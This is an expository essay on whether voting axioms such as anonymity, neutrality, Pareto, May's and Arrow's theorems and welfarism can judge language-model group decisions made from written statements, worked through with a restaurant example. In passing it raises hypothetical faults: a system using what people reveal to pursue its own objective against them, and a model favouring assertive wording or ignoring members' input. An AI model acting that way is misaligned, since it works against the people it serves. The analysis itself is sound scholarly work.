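# Classical voting axioms as a standard for AI group decisions made from written statements

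## Voting axioms and group decisions made from written statements

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' votes, preferences or judgments into a single decision. Since the 1950s, theorists have mainly worked by stating a few simple requirements, called axioms, that any fair way of deciding should meet, then proving which ways of deciding meet them. Three common axioms are anonymity, which requires equal treatment of the voters; neutrality, which requires equal treatment of the options; and the Pareto condition, which requires respect for any preference that all voters share. The theorists who framed these axioms mostly had narrow ballots in mind, in which each voter picks one option or ranks all the options from best to worst.

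Groups now also make decisions by having each member tell a language model what they want, why, and how much it matters to them, then asking it for one answer that is acceptable to everyone. It is unsettled whether the classical voting axioms are a fair standard for such an answer.

Most uses so far are modest. OpenAI brought group chats to ChatGPT in November 2025 so that friends, family or coworkers could plan and decide things together with the model. Its announcement, *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), mentions organising a group dinner. A reviewer, in TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally*, had the model narrow down the choice of film from what each person said they wanted to watch. In workplaces, group members often differ in rank. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models as assistants to several users at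 once, on conflicting instructions, access to confidential data and scheduling meetings. They fixed in advance whose request took precedence, and left the general problem of weighing preferences to later work. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, addressed part of that problem by asking models for one joint recommendation to two users who had each rated five options. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, imagine a chatbot that advises secondary school students on university courses while following written instructions from education authorities, parents' associations and eight competing institutions.

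### Four friends and two restaurants

Suppose four friends have to choose between a Thai and an Italian restaurant. Ana, Ben and Cleo each write that they slightly prefer Thai. Dev writes that he has a severe peanut allergy, that the Thai kitchen uses peanuts, and that Italian is fine. The vote is three to one for Thai. A language model that reads the four messages picks Italian.

The choice looks sensible, but it overrides a clear majority. A voting theorist would ask whether the model broke one of the conditions for a fair decision method, and answering that requires exact definitions.

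A ballot is whatever one member submits, whether a vote, a ranking, a set of ratings or a written statement. A profile is the full list of ballots, one per member. If the friends vote, their profile, listed alphabetically by name, is (Thai, Thai, Thai, Italian). If Cleo changes her mind, the profile is (Thai, Thai, Italian, Italian).

An aggregation rule is a function that turns every possible profile into a group decision. Majority rule turns the first of those profiles into Thai and the second into a tie. A dictatorship of Ana turns both into Thai, because Ana voted Thai in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines the rule as the mapping from profiles to decisions, not the procedure for computing it. Nobody can write down the procedure by which a language model gets from four messages to a restaurant, but if the model gives one answer to each set of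 messages, it still defines a rule, and we can ask which axioms that rule satisfies. Axioms narrow the set of possible rules, which is very large even in small cases. Four voters and two options make 16 profiles, each of which a rule can send to Thai, Italian or a tie, so there are 3^16 rules, about 43 million.

A rule satisfies anonymity if the decision stays the same whenever members swap their whole ballots. Suppose a rule counts Ana's vote twice. If Ana and Ben vote for Thai food while Cleo and Dev vote for Italian, Thai wins 3 to 2. If Ana and Dev then swap ballots, Italian wins, so the rule is not anonymous. Anonymity in this sense does not require secrecy, so friends who vote by a show of hands can use an anonymous rule.

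A rule is neutral if renaming the options in every ballot renames the decision in the same way. Suppose the friends eat Thai only if two thirds of them want it, and otherwise eat Italian. If they split two-two, they eat Italian. Swapping the two names on every ballot leaves the split at two-two, so they still eat Italian, whereas a neutral rule would now choose Thai. People sometimes want a rule that isn't neutral. For example, some juries need a supermajority to convict, which deliberately favours acquittal because defendants are presumed innocent.

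A rule satisfies the Pareto condition if, whenever every member prefers x to y, the group does not choose y. If four friends all prefer Thai food to Italian, for example, the group does not choose Italian. This is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists as weak Pareto, one of the conditions from which the economist Kenneth Arrow derived his impossibility result. Bachmann and colleagues use a stronger variant, which rules out y if at least one member strictly prefers x and nobody prefers y. Both versions allow some outcomes that delight one member and appal the others, so, as they point out, neither has much to do with fairness.

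### What an axiom is for

An axiom constrains a voting rule rather than a single decision, and a rule satisfies it only if it does so for every possible input. In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, which looks for a good way to combine referees' scores, Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) write that social choice theorists reason counterfactually. They imagine situations in which it is clear how a method should behave, and require the method to behave that way. For example, voters in a real election will almost never all prefer one candidate to another, but a rule that could then elect the candidate they all like less would be hard to defend.

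To show that a voting rule breaks anonymity, we must compare the group's actual decision, such as an Italian dinner, with the one the rule would have given if two friends had swapped ballots. Showing that it breaks neutrality also requires a comparison. Of the three axioms, only the Pareto condition can be shown to fail from a single decision, which happens when everybody preferred x to y, x was available, and the group got y.

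Language models complicate this, because a model given the same messages may choose Italian on one run and Thai on the next. Bachmann and colleagues therefore propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how often a system violates an axiom over a large set of test inputs. This rate depends heavily on the choice of inputs.

### May's theorem

The best-known argument that fairness to voters and options leads to majority rule comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), May considered groups that choose between two options, such as Thai and Italian food. A member's vote is 1 if they prefer Thai, −1 if they prefer Italian and 0 if they are indifferent. The group decision is likewise 1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. May imposed four conditions on the function f that maps the members' votes to the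 group decision.

1. It is decisive: it gives exactly one result, possibly a tie, for every profile of votes.
2. It is anonymous: reordering the votes among the members does not change the result.
3. It is neutral: reversing every vote reverses the result, so that f(−v₁, …, −vₙ) = −f(v₁, …, vₙ).
4. It is positively responsive: if the result is a tie or Thai, and one member then moves towards Thai while the others stay put, the result is Thai.

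May proved that majority rule meets all four conditions and that no other rule does.

One step of the proof matters a good deal for written statements. Because the rule is anonymous, the result depends only on how many members voted each way. Suppose Thai wins a two-two split. By neutrality, reversing all four votes makes Italian win. But the reversed votes are also split two-two, so Thai must win again, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out an Italian win, so the result must be a tie. A rule that must always name one restaurant therefore cannot be both anonymous and neutral on votes. Next, let Ana vote Thai and Dev Italian, with Ben and Cleo indifferent, which is again a tie. If Ben switches to Thai, positive responsiveness makes Thai the winner, and Thai still wins if Cleo switches too. This gives Thai its three-to-one victory. The same steps cover any majority for Thai,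 and neutrality then covers majorities for Italian.

None of the four conditions is redundant. Hansen's (2009) slides on May's paper give, for each condition, a rule that breaks only that one. Counting one member twice breaks anonymity. Requiring two thirds for one of the options breaks neutrality. Declaring a tie unless the vote is unanimous breaks positive responsiveness. Adopting both options when the votes are equal breaks decisiveness.

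With three or more options, May's conditions no longer single out one rule. Arrow noticed, as Hansen recounts, that both plurality voting (most first choices wins) and adding up ranks satisfy them. Goodin and List (2006), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, singled out one rule by fixing what the ballot records. If each voter names one option, plurality rule is the only rule that meets a natural extension of the four conditions. If voters may approve of as many options as they like, the same conditions allow more than one rule, including one that gives less weight to each approval the more options a voter approves. Goodin and List had to strengthen anonymity to single out approval voting. They conclude that the best way to combine ballots depends on what information the ballots carry. Replacing a single vote with a list of approvals was enough to stop the conditions from singling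 out one rule, and a written statement, such as a paragraph about allergies, carries far more information than a list of approvals.

### Whether the model broke an axiom

A rule that is based only on the votes of Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, and that meets May's conditions, must choose the Thai restaurant. The model chose the Italian one. This does not by itself show that the model violated anonymity, neutrality or positive responsiveness, because it used their written statements and not just their votes.

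A model that picked Italian in the original case could pass all of these tests. If Ana and Dev exchange whole messages, Ana now has the allergy and Dev slightly prefers Thai. If the model still picks Italian, nothing suggests that it favours Dev as a person. If the names of the two restaurants are then exchanged in all four messages, the Italian kitchen is the one with the peanuts. If the model now picks Thai, nothing suggests that it favours Italian food either. The Pareto condition does not apply, because Dev prefers Italian and the friends are therefore not unanimous.

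The model's decision cannot be a function of the votes. If Dev's message had read only "I slightly prefer Italian", the votes would still be three to one, but a sensible reader would now presumably pick Thai. Someone who treats the votes as the input can object that the model fails May's first condition, since it gives no single result for that profile of votes. One possible reply is that the messages are the input, that the model gives one result for each set of messages, which is all a rule has to do, and that May proved nothing about rules of that kind. The first step of his proof uses anonymity to reduce a profile to a pair of totals, which works only when each ballot contains only a vote. When ballots are texts, anonymity reduces the profile to four texts in no particular order, and someone has to decide what in them is relevant before anything can be counted.

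Both descriptions are correct. The choice between them depends on what a ballot ought to contain, which is a judgment about fairness that has to be made before applying any theorem.

None of this shows that the model decided well. Consider a rule that always follows whoever wrote the longest message. It is anonymous, since the longest message wins no matter who sent it. It is neutral, at least if the two options' names are equally long. It never picks an option that everyone likes less than another, because it follows the preference of someone in the group. In the restaurant case it probably picks Italian, since Dev had the most to explain. But it is a bad rule, and models may have a similar flaw. Yang and colleagues suspect that models without an explicit way of settling conflicts may favour assertive wording. May's conditions allow only one rule for votes, but anonymity, neutrality and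 the Pareto condition together allow both a sensible reading and the longest-message rule for texts.

### Three positions

One response is to keep the axioms and keep the model out of the decision. The friends submit votes, rankings or ratings, a fixed rule combines them, and the model at most helps people work out what they think. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) contains a design for group deliberation that would suit this view. Software learns an explicit model of each participant's priorities, and the language model serves only as an interface for eliciting them. Participants can then see where their priorities conflict and knowingly agree to a compromise. The obvious drawback is that Dev's allergy is left out unless the ballot has a place for it. A defender can reply that the ballot is at fault, much as Goodin and List say of the usual complaints against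 plurality rule. The friends could first strike out any restaurant where one of them cannot safely eat, and then vote. This works for allergies but less well for needs that nobody thought of when designing the form, and the ability to include such needs is a large part of what makes written statements attractive.

A second response is to restate the axioms for text. Bachmann and colleagues treat an AI system as a function of a request and each person's stated preferences, which may be described in ordinary language. They assume only that such a description allows a comparison between any two outcomes. This is enough to restate the Pareto condition and a condition they call participation, under which nobody should do worse by stating their preferences than by staying silent. Researchers have already adapted another axiom in a similar way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern,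 Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on training language models from human judgments, where one answer may appear in dozens of paraphrases. Voting theorists had long worried about rules whose outcome changes when a near-copy of a candidate joins the race. Researchers restated that concern for generated text using a measure of distance between answers, so that adding a near-duplicate should barely affect the scores of unrelated answers. The weak point of restating axioms for text is the comparison between outcomes. A person or, more likely, another model has to infer from Dev's message that he prefers Italian, and a mistake in that inference can hide a violation or make one appear where there is none.

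The third response is to replace some of the axioms. Bachmann and colleagues restate most of them but doubt anonymity. They read it as forbidding unequal weights, though people more affected by a decision may deserve more consideration. They add that a system that ignores everybody satisfies anonymity, and they would prefer a condition that guarantees each person some real influence. Others might replace anonymity with conditions about need or about how much each member has at stake. Du asks who has the authority to choose the rule when reasonable rules give different answers. If the friends had told the model to check with them before making that choice, they could fairly complain about the Italian dinner even if it was the right dinner. The new conditions are harder to test than the ones they replace. One can test anonymity by swapping two messages and seeing whether the answer changes,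 but one could defend almost any answer afterwards as giving need its due weight.

When Dev's statement mentions an allergy, all three responses can lead to the Italian restaurant, the first through an amended ballot. If he instead writes that he hates Thai food and would be miserable all evening, a plain vote gives Thai, while the restated axioms permit either restaurant. Among people who want to replace the axioms, those who give weight to needs but not to strong dislikes will choose Thai, and those who want the least unhappy group will probably choose Italian.

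## Anonymity and neutrality when a ballot is a text

Whether to count Dev's allergy, his dislike or neither is a moral question, but we can work out mathematically which fairness conditions prevent a rule from counting them, and numbers make this easier.

Suppose the four friends rate each restaurant out of ten. Ana, Ben and Cleo each give Thai 6 and Italian 5, while Dev gives Thai 0 and Italian 6. The sum rule chooses the option with the highest total. Thai gets 18 and Italian gets 21, so the friends eat Italian, although three of the four prefer Thai.

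The sum rule meets all three classical axioms. It is anonymous, because a total does not depend on who supplied which number. It is neutral, because swapping the two restaurants' ratings on every ballot swaps their totals. It satisfies the Pareto condition, because an option that everyone rates higher has the higher total. It also satisfies a version of May's positive responsiveness. If the totals are level and Ben raises his rating for Thai, Thai wins. The only reason May's theorem does not apply to the sum rule is that its ballots contain ratings, not just votes.

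If Dev's ratings are divided by ten, he gives Thai 0 and Italian 0.6. Thai still totals 18 but Italian now totals 15.6, so the friends eat Thai. Dev may have the same preferences as before and just use smaller numbers than his friends do, as one person measures a table in centimetres and another in millimetres.

Suppose the friends therefore insist that the decision must not depend on the scale each of them uses, so that anyone can multiply their own ratings by a positive number or add a constant to them without changing the result. The sum rule fails this requirement, and so does every other rule that responds to intensity. Dev's ratings of 0 and 6, multiplied by one sixth and raised by 5, become 5 and 6, which is Ana's mild preference in reverse. Rescaling can turn any unequal pair of ratings into any other pair in the same order, so with two restaurants the result can depend only on which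 one each friend prefers. The ratings then give no more information than votes, and May's theorem leaves only majority rule.

So the ban on intensity comes from the requirement to ignore each person's scale. Anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto condition do not contain it.

There are two decent reasons to accept the requirement anyway. One is that nobody can check whether a 6 from Dev means as much as a 6 from Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if candidates are elected by grades and some voters are tougher graders than others, an A from one voter need not indicate more support than a B from another. The other reason is that intensity is easy to fake. If Cleo sees that Italian is about to win and changes her ratings to Thai 10 and Italian 0, Thai wins 22 to 16. In a majority vote between two options, she has nothing to gain by misreporting. Both reasons concern what a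 group can trust in a ballot, and neither implies that intensity doesn't matter.

### Arrow's theorem and the information in a ranking

Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, applies to ranked ballots. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are choosing among a Thai, an Italian and a Mexican restaurant. Ana ranks them Thai, Italian, Mexican. Ben ranks them Italian, Mexican, Thai, and Cleo ranks them Mexican, Thai, Italian. Two of the three people prefer Thai to Italian, two prefer Italian to Mexican, and two prefer Mexican to Thai, so majority voting on each pair produces a cycle.

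Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better, and set five conditions for it. The rule must accept every combination of rankings. It must return a consistent group ranking, without cycles. If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking must put x above y. The group's ranking of x and y may depend only on how the members rank x against y (independence of irrelevant alternatives). No member may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

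Familiar voting methods each fail at least one condition. Pairwise majority voting fails only the second. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking and adds them up, fails independence, since a voter who moves the Mexican restaurant up or down can change the group's order of the other two. As Lehtinen argues in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory*, the theorem has far-reaching consequences for democracy only if all its conditions are normatively acceptable.

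The choice of ballot adds an assumption that is not among the five conditions. Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and a ranking does not allow such comparisons. Dev's ballot puts Italian above Thai whether Thai food would send him to hospital or he just prefers pasta. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this restriction for elections, where officials often cannot elicit more than a ranking, but that defence does not apply when each member sends a paragraph.

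In 1970 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replaced each person's ranking with numbers that measure how well off each option would leave that person. He specified how much of the numbers a rule may use by stating which profiles contain the same information and requiring the rule to treat those profiles alike. If each person's numbers can be stretched or squeezed separately without changing the information, only the rankings remain, and Arrow's theorem still applies.

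Sen also proved that the impossibility survives if the numbers show how much more a person gains from one option than from another, as long as each person still has a separate scale. This is because independence allows the rule only two numbers from each person when it compares two options, and comparing one gain with another takes three, as d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) repeat in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. So asking the friends for marks out of ten instead of rankings doesn't avoid the impossibility by itself. They also have to assume something about how one friend's marks compare with another's.

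The friends could make two main assumptions. If gains are comparable, it makes sense to say that Dev gains six times as much from the Italian restaurant as Ana loses, and the friends can use the sum rule. If levels are comparable, it makes sense to say that Dev would be worse off at the Thai restaurant than anyone would be at the Italian one. The friends can then use the least-misery rule, which chooses the option whose lowest individual rating is highest. The table applies both rules, and majority rule, to changes in the ratings that may or may not be meaningful.

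| Ratings | Sum rule | Least-misery rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | Italian, 21 to 18 | Italian, 5 to 0 | Thai |
| Dev's ratings divided by ten | Thai, 18 to 15.6 | Italian, 0.6 to 0 | Thai |
| 10 added to both of Dev's ratings | Italian, 31 to 28 | Thai, 6 to 5 | Thai |
| Every 6, from anyone, becomes a 10 | Thai, 30 to 25 | Italian, 5 to 0 | Thai |

Majority rule makes the same choice under all these changes to the ratings, which appeals to people who distrust the numbers. The sum rule's choice stays the same when a constant is added to one person's ratings, and the least-misery rule's choice stays the same when everyone's ratings are stretched in the same way and keep their order. Someone who thinks the four friends have the same preferences in the third row as in the first has a reason to reject the least-misery rule, and someone who thinks this of the fourth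 row has a reason to reject the sum rule.

D'Aspremont and Gevers expressed this contrast in two theorems. Both assume independence, anonymity and a strong Pareto principle, under which an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better for the group. If a rule may compare gains but not levels, the sum rule is the only one that meets these conditions. If it may compare levels but not gains, two further conditions leave only a version of the least-misery rule that breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. The first is that people whose welfare is the same under every option have no influence. The second only excludes the opposite rule, which gives priority to the best-off.

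The two rules can give different results in larger groups. Under the sum rule, Dev's six points outweigh five friends who each slightly prefer Thai, tie with six and lose to seven. Under the refined least-misery rule, they outweigh any number of such friends. Both rules satisfy anonymity, so this kind of fairness does not help to choose between the results.

Written statements can help with comparisons between people, though some help more than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such comparisons are harder to justify if welfare is a private feeling than if it is an objective state. "I have a severe peanut allergy" gives a reader a better basis for comparing Dev with Ana than "I'd give it a 0" or "I'd be miserable" does. But people differ in how they ask for things. *In Defense of Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2002) discusses Sen's warning that people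 in bad situations often learn to want little. A member whom the group usually overrules might describe a serious need in mild words, and a model that judges intensity by tone would score it too low.

### Why reasons drop out

So far, a reason has mattered only as evidence for a number. But the friends might think an allergy should count for more than a dislike, even if Dev would be equally badly off either way. The welfarism theorem shows what they would have to give up to count it that way.

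Welfarism is the view that a decision may depend only on how well off each option leaves each member. D'Aspremont and Gevers derived it from conditions that do not mention it. They modeled a planner who ranks states of society, not a committee that votes, and they describe each person's numbers as that person's utility "seen through the planner's eyes". A language model that reads four messages and estimates how good each dinner would be for each friend is more like this planner than like a procedure that counts votes.

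The theorem concerns rules that rank all the options. It has three conditions.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule must work for every possible profile.
- Independence: the ranking of two options may depend only on information about those two.
- Pareto indifference: if every member is equally well off under two options, the rule must rank them as equally good.

Together these imply that the ranking of any two options depends only on the members' welfare levels. The 1977 paper assumes the strong Pareto principle, but its proof uses only the Pareto indifference part.

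In that version a profile contains only welfare numbers, so one could object that the setup excludes reasons from the start. Blackorby and colleagues use profiles that also include any facts about the individuals and the society under each option. Their independence condition lets the rule use all the facts about the two options it is comparing, but reasons still have no effect on the outcome.

A simplified version of their proof compares two days that differ in only one fact. On Monday, the Thai restaurant would leave the four friends at welfare levels 6, 6, 6 and 0, with Dev at 0 because of an allergic reaction. The Italian restaurant would leave them at 5, 5, 5 and 6. On Friday, the welfare levels are the same, but Dev has no allergy and is at 0 only because he loathes the food. The claim is that the rule must rank the two restaurants the same way on both days.

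1. Imagine a Tuesday just like Monday, but with a Greek restaurant in town. It too would leave the friends at 6, 6, 6 and 0, and Dev's 0 there reflects loathing. Nothing about the Thai or the Italian restaurant has changed since Monday, so by independence their ranking is the same.
2. On Tuesday everyone is equally well off at the Thai and the Greek restaurant. By Pareto indifference these are equally good, so the Greek restaurant compares with the Italian one exactly as the Thai one does.
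3. Imagine a Wednesday just like Tuesday, except that Dev's 0 at the Thai restaurant now reflects loathing too. Nothing about the Greek or the Italian restaurant has changed, so their ranking is the same as on Tuesday.
4. By Pareto indifference the Thai and the Greek restaurant are equally good on Wednesday, so the Thai one compares with the Italian one as the Greek one does.
5. The Thai and Italian restaurants on Wednesday are just as they are on Friday. By independence Friday's ranking is the same as Wednesday's, and therefore the same as Monday's.

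A friend who wants the allergy to count for more must reject one of the three conditions, most naturally Pareto indifference. On Tuesday, this friend would rank the Greek restaurant, where Dev would only sulk, above the Thai one, although nobody would be better off at the Greek one. Blackorby and colleagues regard this preference as an empty gesture. They also point out that it would be worse if it were strong enough to outweigh a small loss of welfare. The rule could then choose the Greek restaurant even if everyone would be slightly better off at the Thai one, which would violate the ordinary Pareto condition.

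Their second reply is that the numbers were wrong. An allergic reaction is worse for Dev than an evening of sulking, and a good account of well-being would put the two at different levels. Blackorby and colleagues say their axioms would lose much of their appeal without an account of well-being that covers every aspect of a good life. This reply works well for the allergy case. In most cases where people seem to care about a reason, they probably care about what it implies for someone's welfare.

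The reply works less well when the objection is about the source of the welfare. In an example from Sen, a poor, hungry person has a welfare level of 40 and a rich person has 100. If the rich person gives up some food, the levels become 70 and 80. Suppose the poor person is a sadist, and letting him torture the rich person would also produce 70 and 80. Pareto indifference makes the two policies equally good, so if the transfer of food is an improvement, the torture is too. Blackorby and colleagues answer that the numbers are not believable, because torture does not replace decent nutrition, its victims suffer for years, and a law that permitted it would have disastrous effects on everyone else.

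That answers the torture case, but not smaller ones. Suppose Ben would like the two restaurants equally, but gives Thai an extra point because he enjoys watching Dev squirm. The extra point is plausible, so a rule that meets the three conditions has to count it as if it came from a love of noodles, though most groups would want to discard it. A model that reads Ben's message can discard it if he is honest about his reason, while a rule that uses only ratings can't. This is a good argument for using statements instead of numbers.

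The theorem shows that the friends cannot discount Ben's pleasure and keep all three conditions, even though each condition looks harmless on its own. It does not settle whether they should discount it. The conflict arises only if the model must treat Monday, Friday and the imaginary days between them consistently. Blackorby and colleagues note that when there is only one profile, as with a single dinner, Pareto indifference is the only condition needed, and it restricts nothing unless two options leave everybody equally well off.

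### Exchanging names and exchanging statements

In a test of anonymity on votes, exchanging members' whole ballots has the same effect as exchanging only the names on them. With written statements the effects can differ, because people mention each other.

Suppose Ana writes that she prefers Thai, Dev that he prefers Italian, Cleo that she has no preference, and Ben that he will go along with whatever Ana wants. A sensible reader counts Ben with Ana and picks Thai. If Ana and Dev exchange statements, Ben's message still defers to Ana, who now wants Italian, so the same reader picks Italian. Under the definition, the reader has broken anonymity, even though Ben, not the reader, gave Ana special treatment. If we instead exchange the names "Ana" and "Dev" everywhere, including in Ben's message, the reader still picks Thai. Exchanging the names throughout is the fairer test for statements that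 refer to other members.

Another option is to exchange the preferences but not the personal facts. Ana would then give Thai a 0, while Dev would keep his allergy and slightly prefer Thai. Blackorby and colleagues report that the usual anonymity axiom for welfare numbers has this form, and they find it hard to defend. Someone might think that a hardworking person deserves extra consideration, and an axiom that exchanges welfare but not hard work rules out that view by assumption. Blackorby and colleagues prefer to exchange both, so that the axiom excludes only the claim that a person deserves special treatment for being that person.

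This axiom is weaker, so it is easier to accept but excludes much less. Suppose the four are colleagues, and Cleo adds "I am the director" to her message. A rule that always follows whoever writes that sentence is anonymous, because if Cleo and Ana exchange statements, the rule follows Ana instead. Exchanging their names throughout the texts does not exclude the rule either, since the sentence contains no name. With plain votes, anonymity prevents a rule from favoring the director because a vote has no room for a job title, but a rule that takes texts can favor her and still be anonymous.

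The axiom constrains decisions again if the group first lists which features of a statement may count. As in Sen's treatment of numbers, two profiles contain the same information if they agree on every listed feature, and they must then lead to the same decision. If the list contains only which option each member prefers, the statements reduce to votes and May's theorem applies. If it contains ratings on a common scale, the group can use either the sum rule or the least-misery rule. If it contains medical needs but not dislikes, Dev's allergy can change the choice of restaurant but his loathing cannot. D'Aspremont and Gevers's later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, similarly assesses axioms by how they filter ethically relevant information.

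If a group lists the features of a statement that may affect the decision, it can check a model one feature at a time. If rank is not on the list, the group can delete "I am the director" and see whether the answer changes. The check is imperfect, because rank also shows in remarks like "I'll put it on the department's card". Some groups will want rank on the list, as in the workplace tests of Yang and colleagues, which fixed in advance whose request took precedence. Someone has to write the list, because theorems only establish which rules remain possible once it exists.

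### Exchanging "Thai" and "Italian"

Neutrality has a similar problem. Swapping the two restaurants' names on a vote gives another vote that somebody could sincerely cast, but swapping them in Dev's message turns it into a false statement that the Italian kitchen uses peanuts and that Thai is fine.

A model that relies only on the four messages would accept the altered one as written and switch to Thai, as neutrality requires. A model that also knows that peanuts are common in Thai cooking and rare in Italian cooking might distrust the message and stay with Italian or ask Dev what he meant. Its knowledge of food would then make it fail the test, though the same knowledge would help if Dev had mentioned the allergy but forgotten to mention the kitchen. A model that simply favours Italian restaurants would fail in the same way, so the test result does not distinguish the two.

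We can fix the test by moving each restaurant's whole description together with its name, or by calling the restaurants A and B and swapping only the letters. If the answer changes, the rule is reacting to a label or to the order of the list, which is hard to defend. But this form of neutrality rules out only that kind of bias. A rule that always picks the cheaper restaurant passes, because the prices move with the names. So does a rule that requires a two-thirds majority for any restaurant that serves curry, even though requiring two-thirds for "Thai" is a standard example of a neutrality violation.

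D'Aspremont and Gevers define a stronger condition, extended neutrality, that would protect the content as well. It requires a rule to treat two pairs of options alike whenever the members' welfare levels match, whatever the options are. This rules out prejudice against curry, but it also rules out every reason unrelated to welfare, since it restates the conclusion of the welfarism theorem. May's neutrality axiom, as they read it, is stricter still about intensity, because it implies that only rankings count. A group that asks for a "neutral" model could mean any of these conditions, which have different consequences for Dev. Label neutrality allows a model to treat his allergy and his loathing differently at the same welfare level. Extended neutrality does not, and May's neutrality, on their reading, counts each as one vote.

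### Weights, and systems that ignore everyone

Bachmann and colleagues object that anonymity forbids unequal weights and that a system that ignores everybody satisfies it. These objections are not equally strong when ballots are texts. Anonymity does exclude weights attached to a person in advance, such as votes for countries in proportion to their population, but it allows weights that follow from the ballot. Under the sum rule, Dev's preference counts for six of Ana's, yet the rule is anonymous because Ana would have the same influence if she had sent the same ratings. A model that gives extra weight to anyone who describes a serious need is anonymous for the same reason. Whether people with more at stake ought to have more say is a separate moral question, but anonymity lets them have it if the stakes are in the statements. The objection about weights still applies when the stakes are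 known only from elsewhere, for instance if the model knows from medical records that Dev has an allergy he did not mention.

When ballots are texts, a system can still be anonymous and neutral about labels while ignoring what everybody wrote. A model that always recommends the nearest restaurant meets both conditions, because it treats all the friends alike and would pick the same place if the restaurants' names were swapped. It violates the Pareto condition only when all the friends prefer a particular restaurant further away.

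Bachmann and colleagues propose a participation condition as a first step towards guaranteeing everyone some influence. It requires that speaking up never hurt the speaker, and some well-known voting rules fail it. Bachmann and colleagues note that the condition is demanding for an AI system, because the system could use what people reveal to pursue its own objective against them. But the nearest-restaurant model meets it trivially, because it gives the same answer whether or not Dev speaks. One of their practical tests has the same gap. It compares a system's answers with and without the stakeholders' input, and raises an alarm if the stakeholders prefer the answer without it. A system that ignores them gives the same answer both times, so the test raises no alarm.

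The nearest-restaurant model lacks a counterpart to positive responsiveness. A simple version would require that, for each member, there be some situation in which changing only that member's statement changes the decision. The sum rule meets this requirement, as Cleo's inflated rating showed, and a group could test a model for it by rewriting one message at a time. The requirement excludes a model that ignores what members write, but not one that responds to the wrong features of their messages. For example, a model that follows the longest message would pass, since any of the four friends could change the decision by writing more.

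## When following a unanimous preference may be wrong

The Pareto condition is the only one of the three classical axioms that makes the decision depend on what the members want. It also looks like the safest, because it applies only when nobody in the group disagrees. If Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev all prefer Thai food to Italian, it is hard to see whom a model would serve by picking Italian.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) argues that the Pareto condition owes its appeal to two other principles. One is that a group's unanimous decisions should take effect, because people are entitled to govern themselves. The other is that an option is better if it leaves everyone better off. The Pareto condition is about preferences rather than decisions or welfare, and people sometimes prefer what is bad for them. Mongin's example is a smoker who prefers to keep smoking, although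 stopping would on the whole be better for him. Broome (1991), in *Weighing Goods*, similarly called the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid", because it is an attempt to derive what is good from what people prefer.

Mongin concluded that a shared preference is not binding by itself, and that we have to look at the reasons behind it. Votes don't include those reasons, but written statements often do, and sometimes the reasons make a unanimous preference look much less convincing.

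### Agreement that rests on incompatible beliefs

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back out. Each man values winning at 1, losing at −5 (the loser dies) and no duel at 0. Each thinks he has an 85 percent chance of winning, so his expected value from the duel is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, which is more than the 0 he gets without it. Because both men prefer the duel, the Pareto condition implies that society cannot prefer to call it off.

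But they can't both be right. A man with probability p of winning expects p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5, which is positive only if p is above five sixths. Their true chances of winning add up to 1, so at most one of them can have a chance that high. Whatever the true chances are, the two expected values add up to −4.

This is spurious unanimity, agreement on a choice that rests on beliefs that cannot all be true. The men disagree about which outcome is best and which is likely, yet these disagreements lead them to the same choice. Mongin showed that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there is always a gamble that both prefer for opposite reasons.

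Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat and both vote to get a dog, but each wants one only if the other walks it. Because the vote is unanimous, any rule that meets the Pareto condition gets them a dog. If they write statements instead, Ana says that Ben is at home in the mornings and can take the dog out, while Ben says a dog is fine as long as Ana does the walks. A model that reads both statements can detect that each is relying on the other to walk the dog.

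This doesn't mean the model should refuse them a dog. Gilboa and colleagues say that they "do not argue that a duel should not take place", only that society should not use the agreement to justify it. The model can tell Ana and Ben what each expects and ask again whether they want a dog. If they then agree to take turns, they have a better reason to get one than before.

Gilboa and colleagues restrict the Pareto condition to options for which all members agree on how likely each outcome is. If every member is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of the members' values. The proof starts with an event that every member considers 50 percent likely. They are all indifferent between a bet on the event and the same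 bet against it, so society must be indifferent too, and must therefore consider the event 50 percent likely. A geometric argument extends this to events on which the members disagree, which makes society's probabilities a weighted sum of theirs. For options with agreed odds, a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then makes society's values a weighted sum as well.

With equal weights, society gives each duellist a 50 percent chance of winning and values the death of either man at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, so it prefers no duel. The theorem doesn't require the weights to be equal or even positive.

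One reason to accept some restriction is that following every unanimous preference is very demanding for a decision maker with consistent beliefs and values. Mongin proved in 1995 that, under some technical conditions, a planner who maximises expected value and respects every unanimous preference must take either its probabilities or its values from a single member of the group.

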